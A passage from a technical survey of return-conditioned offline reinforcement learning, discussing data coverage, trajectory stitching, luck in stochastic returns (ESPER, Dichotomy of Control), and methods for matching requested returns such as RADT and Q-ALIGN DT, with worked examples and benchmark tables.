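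The average training loss would barely reflect a large error at a rare return. Suppose the data always pairs the requested return with one action, but the policy gives that action a probability of 0.1. The loss at that return is $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$. If one training example in a thousand has that return, the error adds only about 0.002 to the average.

#### The same walks under three rewards

Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested the role of coverage with a simulated point mass on a plane. The dataset came from a random walk that drifted towards the top right, with the goal in the centre. They labelled the same movements with three different rewards, so only the returns changed.

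When the reward rose gradually towards the goal, RvS and the Decision Transformer did well, though not as well as implicit Q-learning. When only reaching the goal earned a reward, both did poorly. In the hardest version, each step in a ring around the goal lost 1 point, and because the ring was larger than the goal, a walk that reached the goal usually lost more than it gained. Neither method achieved a positive return in this version. The gradual reward gives more information about where the goal is, so coverage may not explain the whole difference, but good coverage of the movements clearly wasn't enough.

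#### When the best return is exponentially rare

The shortage can be extreme even in a deterministic game. In an example from the same paper, the first move leads to one of two branches. Each correct move then earns 1 point in the better branch and 0.5 points in the worse one, and after a wrong move the player earns nothing more. The behaviour policy moves correctly with probability 0.1 in the better branch and 0.5 in the worse one.

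A return of $k$ takes $k$ correct moves in the better branch, with probability $0.1^k$, or $2k$ correct moves in the worse branch, with probability $0.5^{2k} = 0.25^k$. For $k = 3$, the worse branch is about 16 times as likely to produce that return, so a policy asked for 3 points mostly takes the worse branch. Only returns above $H/2$ are unique to the better branch, and their probability is at most $10^{-H/2}$. With 20 steps, it would take about ten billion trajectories to see one.

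A value-based method needs much less from the training data, which only has to include each move and its reward. The method can then compute that repeating the correct move in the better branch gives the highest return, even if no trajectory repeats it for long.

### Returns that require joining trajectories

Stitching together parts of different recorded trajectories can achieve some returns above the dataset maximum. But each return label is computed from the rest of a single recorded trajectory, so no label gives the return of a stitched one.

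*Free from Bellman Completeness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) proves that this can make any policy fail if it is given only the current state and target. The proof uses two games, each with one state and two possible moves. In a two-step version, game A gives a reward of 1 for moving right at the first step or left at the second. Game B gives a reward of 1 for moving left at either step and nothing for moving right.

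| Game | Recorded moves | Rewards | Returns-to-go |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | left, left | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| A | right, right | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| B | left, right | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| B | right, left | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

Both games give the same training examples. At the first step, left and right are both labeled 1, and at the second, left is labeled 1 and right is labeled 0. But earning the maximum return of 2 requires going right then left in game A, and left twice in game B. If the policy responds to a request for 2 by starting left with probability $p$, its first reward averages $1-p$ in A and $p$ in B, so in at least one game that average is at least half a point below the maximum of 1. The data already include every move, and more copies of these trajectories wouldn't help. The individual rewards would distinguish the two games, but the labels don't include them.

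A Decision Transformer can recover the rewards from successive returns in its history, so this proof doesn't cover it. Zhou and colleagues give a separate theorem with an example equivalent to game B, where nothing in the data shows which first move goes with a return of 2. They assume the model responds to an unfamiliar history by mixing its responses to recorded histories that end in the same state. Since both first moves appear equally often with a return of 1, the policy sometimes starts with the wrong one.

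This result depends heavily on the theorem's assumption, which rules out generalisation between steps. At the second step, the higher return goes with left, and a network that shares weights between steps might apply this pattern to the first step and get 2 points. The assumption fits a lookup table, but a particular network could do better or worse than the theorem predicts.

#### The shortest-path example

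Chen and colleagues nevertheless report that a transformer joined paths successfully. They generated 1,000 random walks of ten steps on a graph with 20 nodes, where every step away from the goal cost 1 point, so the return-to-go was minus the number of steps left. The model predicted returns as well as actions. At each node, the program multiplied the predicted probability of a path of length $k$ by a preference for short paths,

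$$P_{\text{prior}}(k) \propto T + 1 - k,$$

with $T = 10$, then generated a return and an action that went with it. The resulting paths were nearly as short as the best possible ones. About 84% followed a segment of some recorded walk, and 15.8% were new combinations.

The two results are compatible, since the theorems only claim that some games and datasets cause failure. One difference is that, in the graph, the program requested a new return at each node, based on what the model predicted from there. If the shortest recorded path from the start took five steps, but another walk had reached the goal in one step from the second node, the request could change from −5 at the start to −1 at the second node. Subtracting the first step's reward of −1 from the original request would have given −4 instead.

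The data also differed. The walks contain about 10,000 node visits, or 500 per node on average, so most useful continuations occur many times. The next step of a random walk doesn't depend on how it reached the current node, so training does little to make the model rely on the history.

Choosing the target at each step doesn't remove the ambiguity in games A and B. The highest recorded label is 1 at both steps. If that label is the target, the policy picks its first move at random and goes left on its second, which averages 1.5 points in either game. That is more than any recorded trajectory earned, but less than 2.

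#### Tests with scripted trajectories

Brandfonbrener and colleagues built two point-mass datasets to test whether networks combine parts of different trajectories when conditioned on an unseen return. In the easier dataset, some trajectories moved up from the start and others went from the left side to the goal. RvS did almost as well as the value-based methods. The Decision Transformer failed at every target return they tried, apparently because it used the history to identify the upward trajectories and kept following them instead of turning toward the goal.

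RvS also failed on the harder dataset, which added trajectories that went right from the start. Its earlier success seems to have come from following the most common behaviour until it reached states where the requested return appeared in the training data. Here an unsupported request led to something close to behaviour cloning, rather than the collapse RvS shows in some locomotion tasks.

Zhou and colleagues avoid unsupported requests by generating the missing high-return trajectories. They train one model to predict the next state and reward and another to imitate the behaviour policy, then run the two together to simulate trajectories. They keep only those whose predicted return exceeds the dataset maximum and train a return-conditioned policy on them. They tested this in a maze where half the trajectories took a detour to the goal and half covered only the start of the direct route. The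 highest return in the dataset was 71.8. The Decision Transformer averaged 57.2 and their method averaged 91.5, still well below the 137.9 reached in separate recordings of the direct route.

On three simulated robot-arm tasks that required joining two phases, the Decision Transformer never succeeded, while the new method succeeded in 48% to 68% of attempts. But the imitation model alone, which used no target return, succeeded in 38% and 61% of attempts on the two drawer tasks. The simulated trajectories helped most on the third task, picking up an object and placing it in a tray, where they raised the success rate from 7% to 48%. With a simpler prediction model, the method never succeeded on that task.

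### What more data would change

Collecting more trajectories from the same behaviour policy adds examples of rare returns and may raise the dataset maximum. It also steadies the network's response near the top of the data, where a handful of trajectories might otherwise determine the trend. This is realistic for a return that the behaviour policy obtains once in 1,000 attempts, but not for one with probability $10^{-10}$. In that case, the user would need a different behaviour policy, simulated trajectories or labels that combine continuations, as in R2CSL's relabelling.

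If a return depends on an action the behaviour policy never takes, data from the same source will not contain that return, however much is collected. More of this data also cannot help a policy trained on return labels alone to distinguish game A from game B.

If the environment cannot produce a return, such as 120 in a game where the maximum return is 100, the formula remains zero divided by zero no matter how much data anyone records. The designer still has to choose how the policy responds to such a request, and the conservative penalty of Nguyen and colleagues makes that choice explicit.

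## High returns that came from luck

When chance affects the outcome, a return can be a bad target even if the data cover it well. The formula for the ideal policy counts how often the return followed each action, regardless of whether the action or a lucky draw produced it.

One example is a one-step game with two actions. The safe action always gives a return of 1. The gamble gives 5 with probability 0.1 and −1 otherwise, so its average return is −0.4. The behaviour policy picks each action half the time.

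| Requested return | Weight of the safe action | Weight of the gamble | Policy's choice | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | ½ × 0 = 0 | ½ × 0.1 = 0.05 | gamble | −0.4 |
| 1 | ½ × 1 = 0.5 | ½ × 0 = 0 | safe | 1 |
| −1 | ½ × 0 = 0 | ½ × 0.9 = 0.45 | gamble | −0.4 |

A user who requests the dataset maximum of 5 gets an average of −0.4, which is worse than the 0.3 from behaviour cloning. Requesting the worst return produces the same policy. More data wouldn't help, because the weights in the table are already exact. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, a high target selects actions whose returns have a high upper tail instead of a high expectation. The coverage theorem assumes near-determinism, which excludes such games.

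A predicted upper quantile can fail in the same way, since the 0.99 quantile of the returns in this game is 5. Expert-return sampling does better here. With the weight $e^{R/12}$ and no percentile cut, an ideal model would pick the safe action 53% of the time, because the formula averages over the gamble's losses as well as its wins. The variant that takes the highest of 128 draws would set the target return to 5 almost every time.

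### Grouping trajectories that differ only by luck

Keeping only the episodes that returned 5 makes the gamble appear to win every time, because it removes all the losses. *You Can't Count on Luck* proposes a method called ESPER (short for environment-stochasticity-independent representations). It accounts for the losses by replacing each trajectory's return with the average return of a group of trajectories that show the same behaviour and differ only by luck.

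A theorem in the paper states which labels a policy can reliably achieve. Write $I(\tau)$ for the label of trajectory $\tau$. If the label $z$ occurs in the data, an ideal policy with memory achieves it every time exactly when

$$P_\beta(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}) = P_\beta(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1},\, I(\tau) = z).$$

In words, the label must not help predict the next state once the history is known. If winning and losing count as next states, knowing that the label is 5 raises the probability of winning the gamble from 0.1 to 1, so this label fails the condition. A label that records only the player's action satisfies it.

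ESPER learns such labels in three stages:

1. A clustering network reads each trajectory and assigns it to a group. It trains against a second network, which uses the group label to help predict the next state.
2. A return predictor learns the average return of each group.
3. An ordinary return-conditioned policy trains on the data with these averages as its labels.

The clustering network minimises

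$$-\beta_{\text{act}} \log p(a_t \mid s_t, I(\tau)) + \beta_{\text{adv}} \log p(s_{t+1} \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, s_t, a_t, I(\tau)),$$

where $\beta_{\text{act}}$ and $\beta_{\text{adv}}$ set the balance between the terms. The second term favours labels that make the next state harder to predict. Putting every trajectory in one group would be an easy way to achieve that, so the first term favours labels that help to predict the actions.

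In the example, ESPER should label every safe episode 1 and every gamble −0.4. The policy then takes the safe action when given a target of 1. A target of 5 becomes out-of-distribution, even though 5% of the episodes returned 5. The user must therefore choose the target from the new labels, whose maximum is 1.

In a deterministic environment the next state is predictable without a label, so the clustering network can give each trajectory its own group. ESPER then reduces to ordinary return conditioning. It averaged 64.2 over the nine locomotion datasets, compared with 62.7 for the Decision Transformer.

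### ESPER on gambling, Connect Four and 2048

The paper introduces three tasks with more randomness than the usual benchmarks. The table gives each method's best average return, with the target return tuned for methods that use one. The highest possible average is 1 on every task. CQL stands for conservative Q-learning.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
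| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The gambling task has one action that always returns 1 and two gambles that lose on average. One gamble averages −2.5 but returns 1 half the time. When the user requests 1, the ideal policy picks this gamble a third of the time and averages $\tfrac23 \times 1 - \tfrac13 \times 2.5 = -0.17$. A more modest request solved the problem in the two-action example, but it fails here because the safe action and this gamble can both return 1.

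In a Connect Four task, the opponent plays perfectly except that it fails to block the rightmost column 20% of the time. The agent moves first, so it can guarantee a win by playing well. It can also stack four pieces in the rightmost column, which wins only if the opponent fails to block. Half the data comes from a nearly optimal player and half from one that always stacks on the right. Both players produce wins with a return of 1, so the return doesn't distinguish skill from luck.

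The size of ESPER's lead in Connect Four is unclear. The paper's table gives the Decision Transformer 0.80, but its text puts the limit for a return-conditioned agent at 0.2, close to the 0.24 reported for a feed-forward network. A rough calculation supports the table's figure. If the careful player always won and the other won one game in five, one in six recorded wins would be lucky, and an agent that copied the two players in proportion to their wins would average about 0.73.

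It is also unclear how much of the gap between 0.57 and 0.81 on 2048 reflects a limit of return conditioning. The data mixes random play with an expert's. Using all 5 million steps instead of 5% did not improve the return-conditioned agent, but it brought ESPER's returns closer to its targets. However, an ordinary Decision Transformer scored 0.93 on 2048 in the Decoupled Decision Transformer tests mentioned earlier, which may have used different data or a different set-up.

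The gambling task is the clearest evidence, because the arithmetic predicts the failure and ESPER removes it. In a further test on that task, ESPER agents trained with different settings performed worse if their labels helped to predict the next state, which supports the explanation.

The ESPER paper tuned the number of groups and the loss weights by grid search for each environment, and it warns that training two networks against each other can be unstable. The method can also fail where the next state is hard to model. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) still relabels offline trajectories, to make a decision transformer more robust in games with random transitions.

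### Dichotomy of Control and the Critic-Guided Decision Transformer

Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, condition the policy on a learned summary $z$ of the trajectory instead of a return. They require

$$\text{MI}(r_t;\, z \mid \text{history}, s_t, a_t) = 0, \qquad \text{MI}(s_{t+1};\, z \mid \text{history}, s_t, a_t) = 0,$$

where MI, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity helps to predict another. So $z$ may describe the agent's future actions but must contain no information about lucky rewards or transitions.

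At the start of an episode, this method samples many values of $z$, estimates the average return for each with a value function, and keeps the one with the highest estimate, so nobody requests a target return. In the example, a value of $z$ that represents gambling would get an estimate of −0.4, and one that represents the safe action would get 1.

Yang and colleagues object that ESPER's labels ignore random rewards, and that two very different behaviours with the same average return get the same label, so the policy may mix them. They also found a counterexample to ESPER's original theorem, which covered policies without memory. The theorem given above is the corrected version. Policies without memory still worked well in ESPER's experiments.

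The Critic-Guided Decision Transformer still takes a requested return, but its training loss includes a second term. A critic estimates the mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$ of the return after an action, and the extra term is the expectile loss of

$$u = \frac{\hat R_t - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

It penalises the policy when the expected return of its action differs from the return-to-go label. With a level above 0.5, the penalty is larger for falling short of the label than for exceeding it.

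*Critic-Guided Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning* tests this on a two-armed game that Yang and colleagues had used. One arm gives a return of 1 with probability $1-p$ and the other with probability $p$, and the behaviour policy picks the better arm with probability $p$. At $p = 0.1$, wins on each arm make up 9% of all episodes. An ideal policy given a target of 1 therefore picks each arm half the time and averages 0.5, while always picking the better arm would average 0.9. Both newer methods came close to that best possible average, but the Decision Transformer did not.

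Both arms in this test have the same spread, so it leaves out the important case where the spreads differ. In the safe-or-gamble example, a request for 5 is 5.4 above the gamble's mean, and the gamble's spread is 1.8, so $u = 3$. The safe action's mean is only 4 below the request, but its spread is zero, so $u$ is enormous. Taken literally, the extra term would favour the gamble unless the critic wrongly estimated the safe action's spread at more than 1.33. The paper doesn't test a choice like this. Its gain on the locomotion datasets, from an average of 77.7 to 82.4, is little evidence of how the method handles luck, since those tasks are deterministic.

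### Upside-down reinforcement learning with new episodes

A learner that collects its own data will keep gambling if it keeps requesting a return of 5, even though the gamble usually loses. Hindsight labelling gives each loss a label of −1 and each win a label of 5, so the only new examples for a target of 5 are gambles that won.

*Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) proves that such a learner can get worse even when it starts from the best policy. Its example has two goals, two actions and one-step episodes. Each action reaches its own goal with probability $\alpha$ and the other goal with probability $1-\alpha$. The user requests each goal half the time, and the best policy always picks the matching action.

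Each round of training pools the episodes from both requests and labels them with the goal that the agent actually reached. Under the best policy, the pooled data contains each action equally often. By Bayes' rule, the new policy picks the matching action with probability $\alpha$ instead of 1. Its success rate becomes

$$\alpha \cdot \alpha + (1-\alpha)(1-\alpha).$$

With $\alpha = 0.6$, the success rate falls from 0.60 to 0.52 after one round and stays there, apart from sampling noise. In a deterministic environment, where $\alpha = 1$, the success rate does not fall. So "diverge" here means moving away from the best policy and settling on a worse one.

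Štrupl and colleagues also prove, more generally, that the learner cannot converge to the best policy if two goals require different actions on the last step and every action has some chance of reaching either goal. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that fits it perfectly, so neither more episodes nor a larger network would remove the problem. Goals can include returns if the state keeps a running total of the reward. Existing versions of the algorithm have still worked in random environments, and Štrupl and colleagues leave open when a suboptimal policy is still good.

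### The optimisation problem that success conditioning solves

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) accepts that conditioning on success doesn't find the best policy, and asks what it finds instead. Suppose every episode either succeeds or fails. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the probability of success after action $a$ when the behaviour policy continues, and let $V(s)$ be its average over the behaviour policy's actions. The success-conditioned policy is then

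$$\pi_+(a \mid s) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}.$$

This policy is the exact solution of a trust-region problem, in which a method looks for the largest improvement it can make while staying close to the old policy:

$$\max_\pi \sum_s d(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\left[Q(s,a) - V(s)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_s d^+(s)\, \chi^2(s) \le \sum_s d^+(s)\, \mathcal{I}(s).$$

Here $d(s)$ is how often the behaviour policy visits state $s$ in an average episode, and $d^+(s)$ is the same count for successful episodes. The other two quantities are

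$$\chi^2(s) = \sum_a \frac{\left(\pi(a \mid s) - \beta(a \mid s)\right)^2}{\beta(a \mid s)}, \qquad \mathcal{I}(s) = \frac{\text{Var}_{a \sim \beta}\left[Q(s,a)\right]}{V(s)^2}.$$

The first measures how far the policy moves, with a heavy penalty for actions that the behaviour policy rarely took. The second, action-influence, measures how much the choice of action affects the chance of success. At the solution, in every state, both equal the relative gain in success from following $\pi_+$ for one step.

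In the two-armed game with $p = 0.1$, the behaviour policy succeeds 18% of the time and the success-conditioned policy 50%, a relative gain of 1.78. The distance $\chi^2$ and the action-influence are also 1.78, as the identity requires. The Decision Transformer therefore improves greatly on the data in this game, but still falls well short of the best arm.

The paper also proves that the gain over a whole episode is at least as large:

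$$V_{\pi_+}(s) \ge \left(1 + \mathcal{I}(s)\right) V(s).$$

Exact success conditioning never reduces the success rate, even in random environments, but it may barely raise it. For example, if two equally common actions succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, conditioning raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, which is 1% of the gain from always choosing the better action. A user can detect such a small gain without running any episodes by comparing the old and new policies' action probabilities on the successful recordings.

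The guarantee is consistent with the decline that Štrupl and colleagues found. In their example, it applies to the pooled behaviour policy, which ignores the request and reaches a given goal half the time. Conditioning raises that rate to 0.52, as the identity predicts for an action-influence of 0.04. The drop from 0.60 occurs because pooling discards the connection between requests and actions before conditioning begins.

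The guarantee assumes exact conditioning, but a trained network only approximates $\pi_+$. The approximation error can matter more in a random environment, because the successful recordings include lucky states that the policy may rarely reach by itself.

### Applying the result to the gamble

Most tasks have returns instead of success or failure, so someone has to define success. The 2026 paper rescales the return to a number $Y$ between 0 and 1, then labels the episode a success with probability $Y$. This preserves the objective because the average success rate equals the average rescaled return, so the guarantee applies to the return itself.

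A return threshold is a different definition, and it can change which actions look good. The paper compares the one-step gains of the two resulting policies, marking quantities for the threshold with a tilde:

$$\frac{\text{gain with the threshold}}{\text{gain with the faithful label}} = \sqrt{\frac{\tilde{\mathcal I}(s)}{\mathcal I(s)}} \cdot \text{Corr}_{a \sim \beta}\left(Q(s,a),\, \tilde Q(s,a)\right).$$

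A threshold helps if it separates the actions more sharply than the faithful label does and still ranks them in roughly the right order. If an action's chance of passing the threshold is negatively correlated with its average reward, conditioning makes the policy worse. The paper illustrates this with 100 arms, of which 99 have widely scattered rewards averaging 0.5 and one reliably gives about 0.9. Moderately high thresholds beat the faithful label because the good arm almost always passes them. Very high thresholds favour the scattered arms, and the average return falls below the behaviour policy's.

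The safe-or-gamble game behaves the same way. Rescaling its returns with $Y = (R+1)/6$ gives the safe action an average return of 1/3 and the gamble an average of 0.1.

| What counts as success | Probability of gambling | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Every episode (behaviour cloning) | 50% | 0.30 |
| Faithful label | 23% | 0.68 |
| Return of at least 1 | 9% | 0.87 |
| Return of exactly 1 | 0% | 1.00 |
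| Return of 5 | 100% | −0.40 |

The guarantee therefore holds for the faithful label, but when a user requests 5, the theorem guarantees only that returns of 5 become more common. They rise from 5% to 10% of episodes, but the average return falls because the two definitions of success rank the actions in opposite orders. The correlation is −1, and the formula gives a ratio of −1.86, which matches a loss of 0.70 against a gain of 0.38.

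The faithful label avoids the trap without requiring a choice of target, but the policy earns much less than it could. The result also depends on the lowest return assumed when rescaling. If the user rescaled as though returns could go down to −11, the two actions would have nearly equal success rates, and the policy would still gamble 47% of the time. A threshold of 1 does better in this game, but choosing it requires knowing that returns of 1 are reliable and returns of 5 are not.

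## Making achieved returns match requested returns

Most of the methods so far use a high target return to get a high score, but some applications need a policy that achieves the specific return requested. A game developer, for example, may want one opponent that can play at several levels, including one suitable for beginners. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (Tanaka, Abe and colleagues, 2024) also mentions simulated crowds whose members differ in skill, and animated figures that walk or run depending on the request. Without a policy that follows its target, a developer would have to retrain with altered rewards for each level, or save partly trained policies and test how well each one plays.

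### The error between target and achieved return

Tanaka and colleagues define the target-matching error for a target $g_1$ as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|\,g_1 - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\,\right|\,\right]$$

and average it over a range of targets. Two invented policies show how far this measure can disagree with the highest score.

| Requested return | Policy A achieves | Policy B achieves |
|---|---|---|
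| 0 | 90 | 0 |
| 25 | 90 | 25 |
| 50 | 90 | 50 |
| 75 | 90 | 75 |
| 100 | 90 | 80 |
| Mean error | 44 | 4 |

A test that requests only a return of 100 would favour policy A, even though its behaviour doesn't depend on the target. A policy that always achieved a return of 50 would have a mean error of 30, so even an error of that size doesn't show that the target affects the return.

The absolute value belongs inside the expectation. If an opponent asked for 50 scores 0 in half its games and 100 in the rest, its average matches the request even though every game misses by 50. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* averages the achieved scores for each target, then takes the root mean square of the gaps over all targets. That measure doesn't detect such failures and penalises large gaps more heavily, so errors from the two papers aren't comparable.

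### Return-Aligned Decision Transformer

Tanaka and colleagues trained a Decision Transformer on medium-replay data from Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and tracked the remaining target return during episodes. For every initial target, the remaining target fell in a nearly straight line and ended far below zero. The policy kept collecting reward at the same rate after it had met its target.

The model's first attention layer put most of its weight on states and very little on returns. Because the target can affect the action only through attention, this low weight is a plausible cause of the mismatch between achieved and requested returns. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the Decision Transformer's stability at extreme targets to the same property.

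The Return-Aligned Decision Transformer (RADT) takes the returns out of the main sequence. Self-attention runs over states and actions alone, and the returns enter each layer in two other ways. The "sequence return aligner" is an attention step that can only look at returns. For the state or action vector $x_i$ it computes

$$z_i = \sum_{j} \alpha_{ij}\, W \hat R_j, \qquad \sum_j \alpha_{ij} = 1, \qquad x_i' = x_i + (1 + \lambda_i) \odot z_i,$$

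where $j$ runs over the returns in the window up to the current step, $W$ is a learned matrix applied to the return's vector, and a small layer computes $\lambda_i$ from $x_i$ and $z_i$. The weights sum to one, so the model can't shift them to the states, although it could still cancel the result by learning $\lambda_i = -1$. The "stepwise return aligner" rescales and shifts every state and action vector by amounts that depend on the return at the same step. This is the adaptive layer normalisation of the Decoupled Decision Transformer, applied throughout the network instead of once at the end.

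Tanaka and colleagues tested seven equally spaced targets between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the returns in each dataset, so every target was within the range of the data. The table shows the errors averaged over four bodies (the usual three and Ant), on a scale where the lowest target is 0 and the highest is 100.

| Data | Decision Transformer | RADT |
|---|---|---|
| Medium-replay | 12.7 | 3.4 |
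| Medium-expert | 17.3 | 8.9 |
| Medium | 28.5 | 20.0 |

Overall, the error fell by 44.6%. On four Atari games it fell by 65.5%, largely because of Qbert, where it dropped from 184 to 41. The Decision Transformer's figure for Qbert has a standard error of 137, so the exact size of that drop is unreliable. On the other three games, the average error roughly halved, from 28 to 14.

RADT barely helped on HalfCheetah medium, where the error fell only from 36.9 to 36.3. A policy that always returned the midpoint of the range would have had an error of 28.6. Tanaka and colleagues attribute this to the data, whose returns cluster in a small part of the range, so most targets have few examples.

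Tests of the components show that forcing the attention onto the returns accounts for little of the improvement in locomotion, and that the way the return then enters the state vector matters more. On medium-replay data, with errors scaled so that the Decision Transformer's is 1, the full model's error averages 0.32 over the four bodies. The error is 0.41 with the stepwise aligner alone and 0.58 with the sequence aligner alone, and the latter rises to 0.86 without the learned scaling $\lambda$. On Atari the sequence aligner does better than the stepwise aligner, with an error of 0.55 against 0.68.

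RADT took 466 seconds for 10,000 training steps, compared with 363 for the Decision Transformer, and used 13% more memory. With high target returns, it scored above the Decision Transformer's published results on all nine of the usual locomotion datasets, so following the target did not lower its performance at the top of the range.

### Q-ALIGN DT

The method that *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* proposes, Q-ALIGN DT, keeps the returns in the sequence and changes the training loss. It uses a value function $Q$ to test whether a higher target leads to a better action. During training, the program adds a random shift $\delta$ to every target in the window and compares the action $\hat a_i^{\delta}$ that the model now predicts with the original prediction $\hat a_i$. The extra loss is

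$$L_{\text{align}} = \sum_i \mathbb{1}\left[\text{wrong order}\right] \cdot \left|\,Q(s_i, \hat a_i^{\delta}) - Q(s_i, \hat a_i)\,\right|.$$

The order is wrong if raising the target lowers the value of the action, or if lowering the target raises it. Suppose the action for a target of 3,000 has a value of 2,800. If raising the target to 3,500 produces an action with a value of 2,600, the penalty is 200. If the new action has a value of 2,801, there is no penalty, although the value has hardly changed. The loss therefore enforces only the order, and the usual imitation term has to keep the values at the right level.

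A variant that kept rewarding a wider gap after the order was right did much worse, and the score on Walker2d medium fell from 95.1 to 14.3. According to the paper, widening the gap further drives the policy towards actions whose values are unreliable.

For Hopper, the shifts have a standard deviation of 10,000 points, while an expert earns about 3,200, so more than a third of the shifts raise the target by more than an expert's whole return. Training therefore constrains how the policy responds to targets above the dataset maximum, which the ordinary loss does not. ConserWeightive Behavioral Cloning also trains on raised targets, but it pairs them with recorded actions, whereas this method uses the value function to determine which actions are better.

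A different shift, always upwards and of fixed size, applies when the program trains the value function. The training target for $Q(s_i, a_i)$ is

$$r_i + \gamma\, Q'\left(s_{i+1},\, \pi'(s_{i+1},\, g_{i+1} + \Delta)\right),$$

where $Q'$ and $\pi'$ are slowly updated copies of the networks (the method uses the lower of two value estimates) and $\Delta$ lies between 500 and 10,000 points in locomotion. $Q$ then estimates what the policy would earn if asked for more than the recording contains. This co-training turns out to be essential. With a value function that stayed fixed after pretraining, the average matching error rose from 9.1 to 23.1, slightly worse than the plain Decision Transformer's 21.4. Most of the damage was at low targets, where the agent fell over in the first few steps.

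#### The guarantee for high targets

A theorem in the paper states that, as the target grows without limit, the policy picks the action with the highest value:

$$\lim_{g \to \infty} \pi(s, g) = \arg\max_a Q(s,a).$$

When the requested return is higher than every recorded return, the imitation term has no examples, so only the ordering term remains. That term is zero only if no recorded action has a higher value than the one the policy picks. The proof assumes that the value function is fixed, that training minimises the loss perfectly, and that the data contain every action in every state. No finite dataset of motor torques meets the last condition. The result also concerns the action with the highest estimated value, which is the best action only if the estimates are right. A companion theorem shows that a large enough $\Delta$ leads to the best value function the data support, but in practice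 large values made training unstable, and the paper uses moderate ones.

The paper also gives a counting argument for why enforcing the order reduces the matching error. With ten actions and ten possible targets, there are $10^{10}$ ways to assign an action to each target in a given state, but only 92,378 in which the value never falls as the target rises. In the finite-data bound of Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the error depends on the fourth root of the logarithm of the number of possible assignments. Enforcing the order halves the logarithm, which shrinks that part of the bound by only about 16%. The measured error fell by more than half, which suggests that having fewer possible assignments accounts for at most a small part of the effect.

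#### Scores and matching errors

The paper's targets range from a random policy's return to an expert's, and the range is the same for all datasets of a body. For HalfCheetah medium and medium-replay, much of that range is far above the returns in the data, so the paper tests targets both below and above the dataset maximum, but it doesn't report those results separately. QT is the Q-value regularized Transformer. RADT's average score combines figures from both papers.

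| Method | Average score, nine datasets | Average matching error | Error, Walker2d medium-expert | Error, HalfCheetah medium-replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 76.2 | 21.4 | 18.9 | 30.9 |
| RADT | 82.0 | 18.6 | 10.2 | 50.2 |
| QT | 89.8 | 34.2 | 63.7 | 28.3 |
| Q-ALIGN DT | 95.2 | 9.0 | 6.8 | 17.8 |

QT is a real example of policy A. On Walker2d medium-expert, it scores 112.6 and has a matching error of 63.7. That is close to the error of 69 that a policy would have if it scored 112.6 whatever return was requested. QT's training rewards high-value actions at every target, so requesting a low return has little effect.

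The table's error of 50 for RADT on HalfCheetah medium-replay is surprising, because Tanaka and colleagues measured an error of only 1.8 on this dataset for targets within the data. RADT scores about 41 there when given a high target, and a policy that always scored 41 would have an error of 30, so RADT's return must have dropped well below 41 at many of the high targets. This fits what happened to DT-Concat, which joined each state and return into one token. A network that can't ignore its target follows it more closely within the data, but is less protected against such drops when the target lies outside the data.

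Q-ALIGN DT seems to avoid this. Its errors are close to those expected of a policy that matches every requested return up to its own score and then levels off. On HalfCheetah medium, where Q-ALIGN DT scores 65.3, such a policy would have an error of 11.8, and the measured error is 12.4. On medium-replay, the same calculation gives 16.2, and the measured error is 17.8.

The scores in the table probably come from the best checkpoint of each run, and finding that checkpoint requires test episodes. At the end of training, the averages were 92.1 for Q-ALIGN DT, 83.2 for QT and 73.8 for the Decision Transformer. Q-ALIGN DT also adds a convolution to the attention inputs, but most of the reduction in matching error comes from the ordering loss, which by itself lowered the error from 21.4 to 12.8. The convolution alone lowered it to 19.3. Training Q-ALIGN DT took 6 hours 22 minutes, compared with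 4 hours 36 minutes for the Decision Transformer.

Sparse rewards remain a weakness. The correlation between predicted values and achieved returns was 0.94 on Hopper medium but 0.26 on one of the AntMaze datasets, so the ordering loss had a much weaker signal there.

#### Running at a chosen speed

In a further test, the simulated cheetah had to run at a given speed between 0 and 3, losing points at each step for the difference between its actual and given speeds. The model had trained only on the ordinary HalfCheetah medium-expert data, where running faster always earns more reward, and the requested return was the only way to control it. Over 200 steps, Q-ALIGN DT averaged −142.3, a loss of about 0.7 points per step, including a small penalty for effort. The Decision Transformer averaged −764.6 and RADT −754.7. Methods trained on the speed task itself ranged from −273.6 to −38.6.

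*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* calls this "zero-shot" transfer, but it still requires finding which return produces which speed. The paper tried 40 candidate returns at the lowest speed and 40 at the highest, then interpolated linearly. With five candidates at each end, the result was only slightly worse, at −158.5. The fact that linear interpolation works is good evidence of a regular response. These requests lie at the low end of the data, since a policy cloned from medium data already earns about 5 points per step, mostly for speed. The test therefore provides no evidence about targets above the dataset maximum.

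Q-ALIGN DT had the best average (−1,638) of the five methods compared, over 1,000 steps at requested speeds from 4 to 10. RADT came closer to the requested speed at 6, 7 and 8.

### Checking candidate actions at run time

Pei and colleagues leave more of the correction until the policy runs. Their method, called Doctor, trains one transformer to fill in returns, states and actions hidden at random from recorded trajectories, and to estimate the value of an action. Each step of an episode then goes as follows:

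1. Draw 300 targets at random from an interval around the current target $g_t$. The interval extends 5% of the dataset maximum to each side.
2. Generate one candidate action $a_i$ from each.
3. Estimate the value $Q(a_i)$ of every candidate.
4. Carry out the candidate for which $|Q(a_i) - g_t|$ is smallest.
5. Set $g_{t+1} = (g_t - r_t)/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

If $Q^*$ is the true value and the estimates are off by at most $\epsilon$ for the candidates at hand, the chosen action $a$ satisfies

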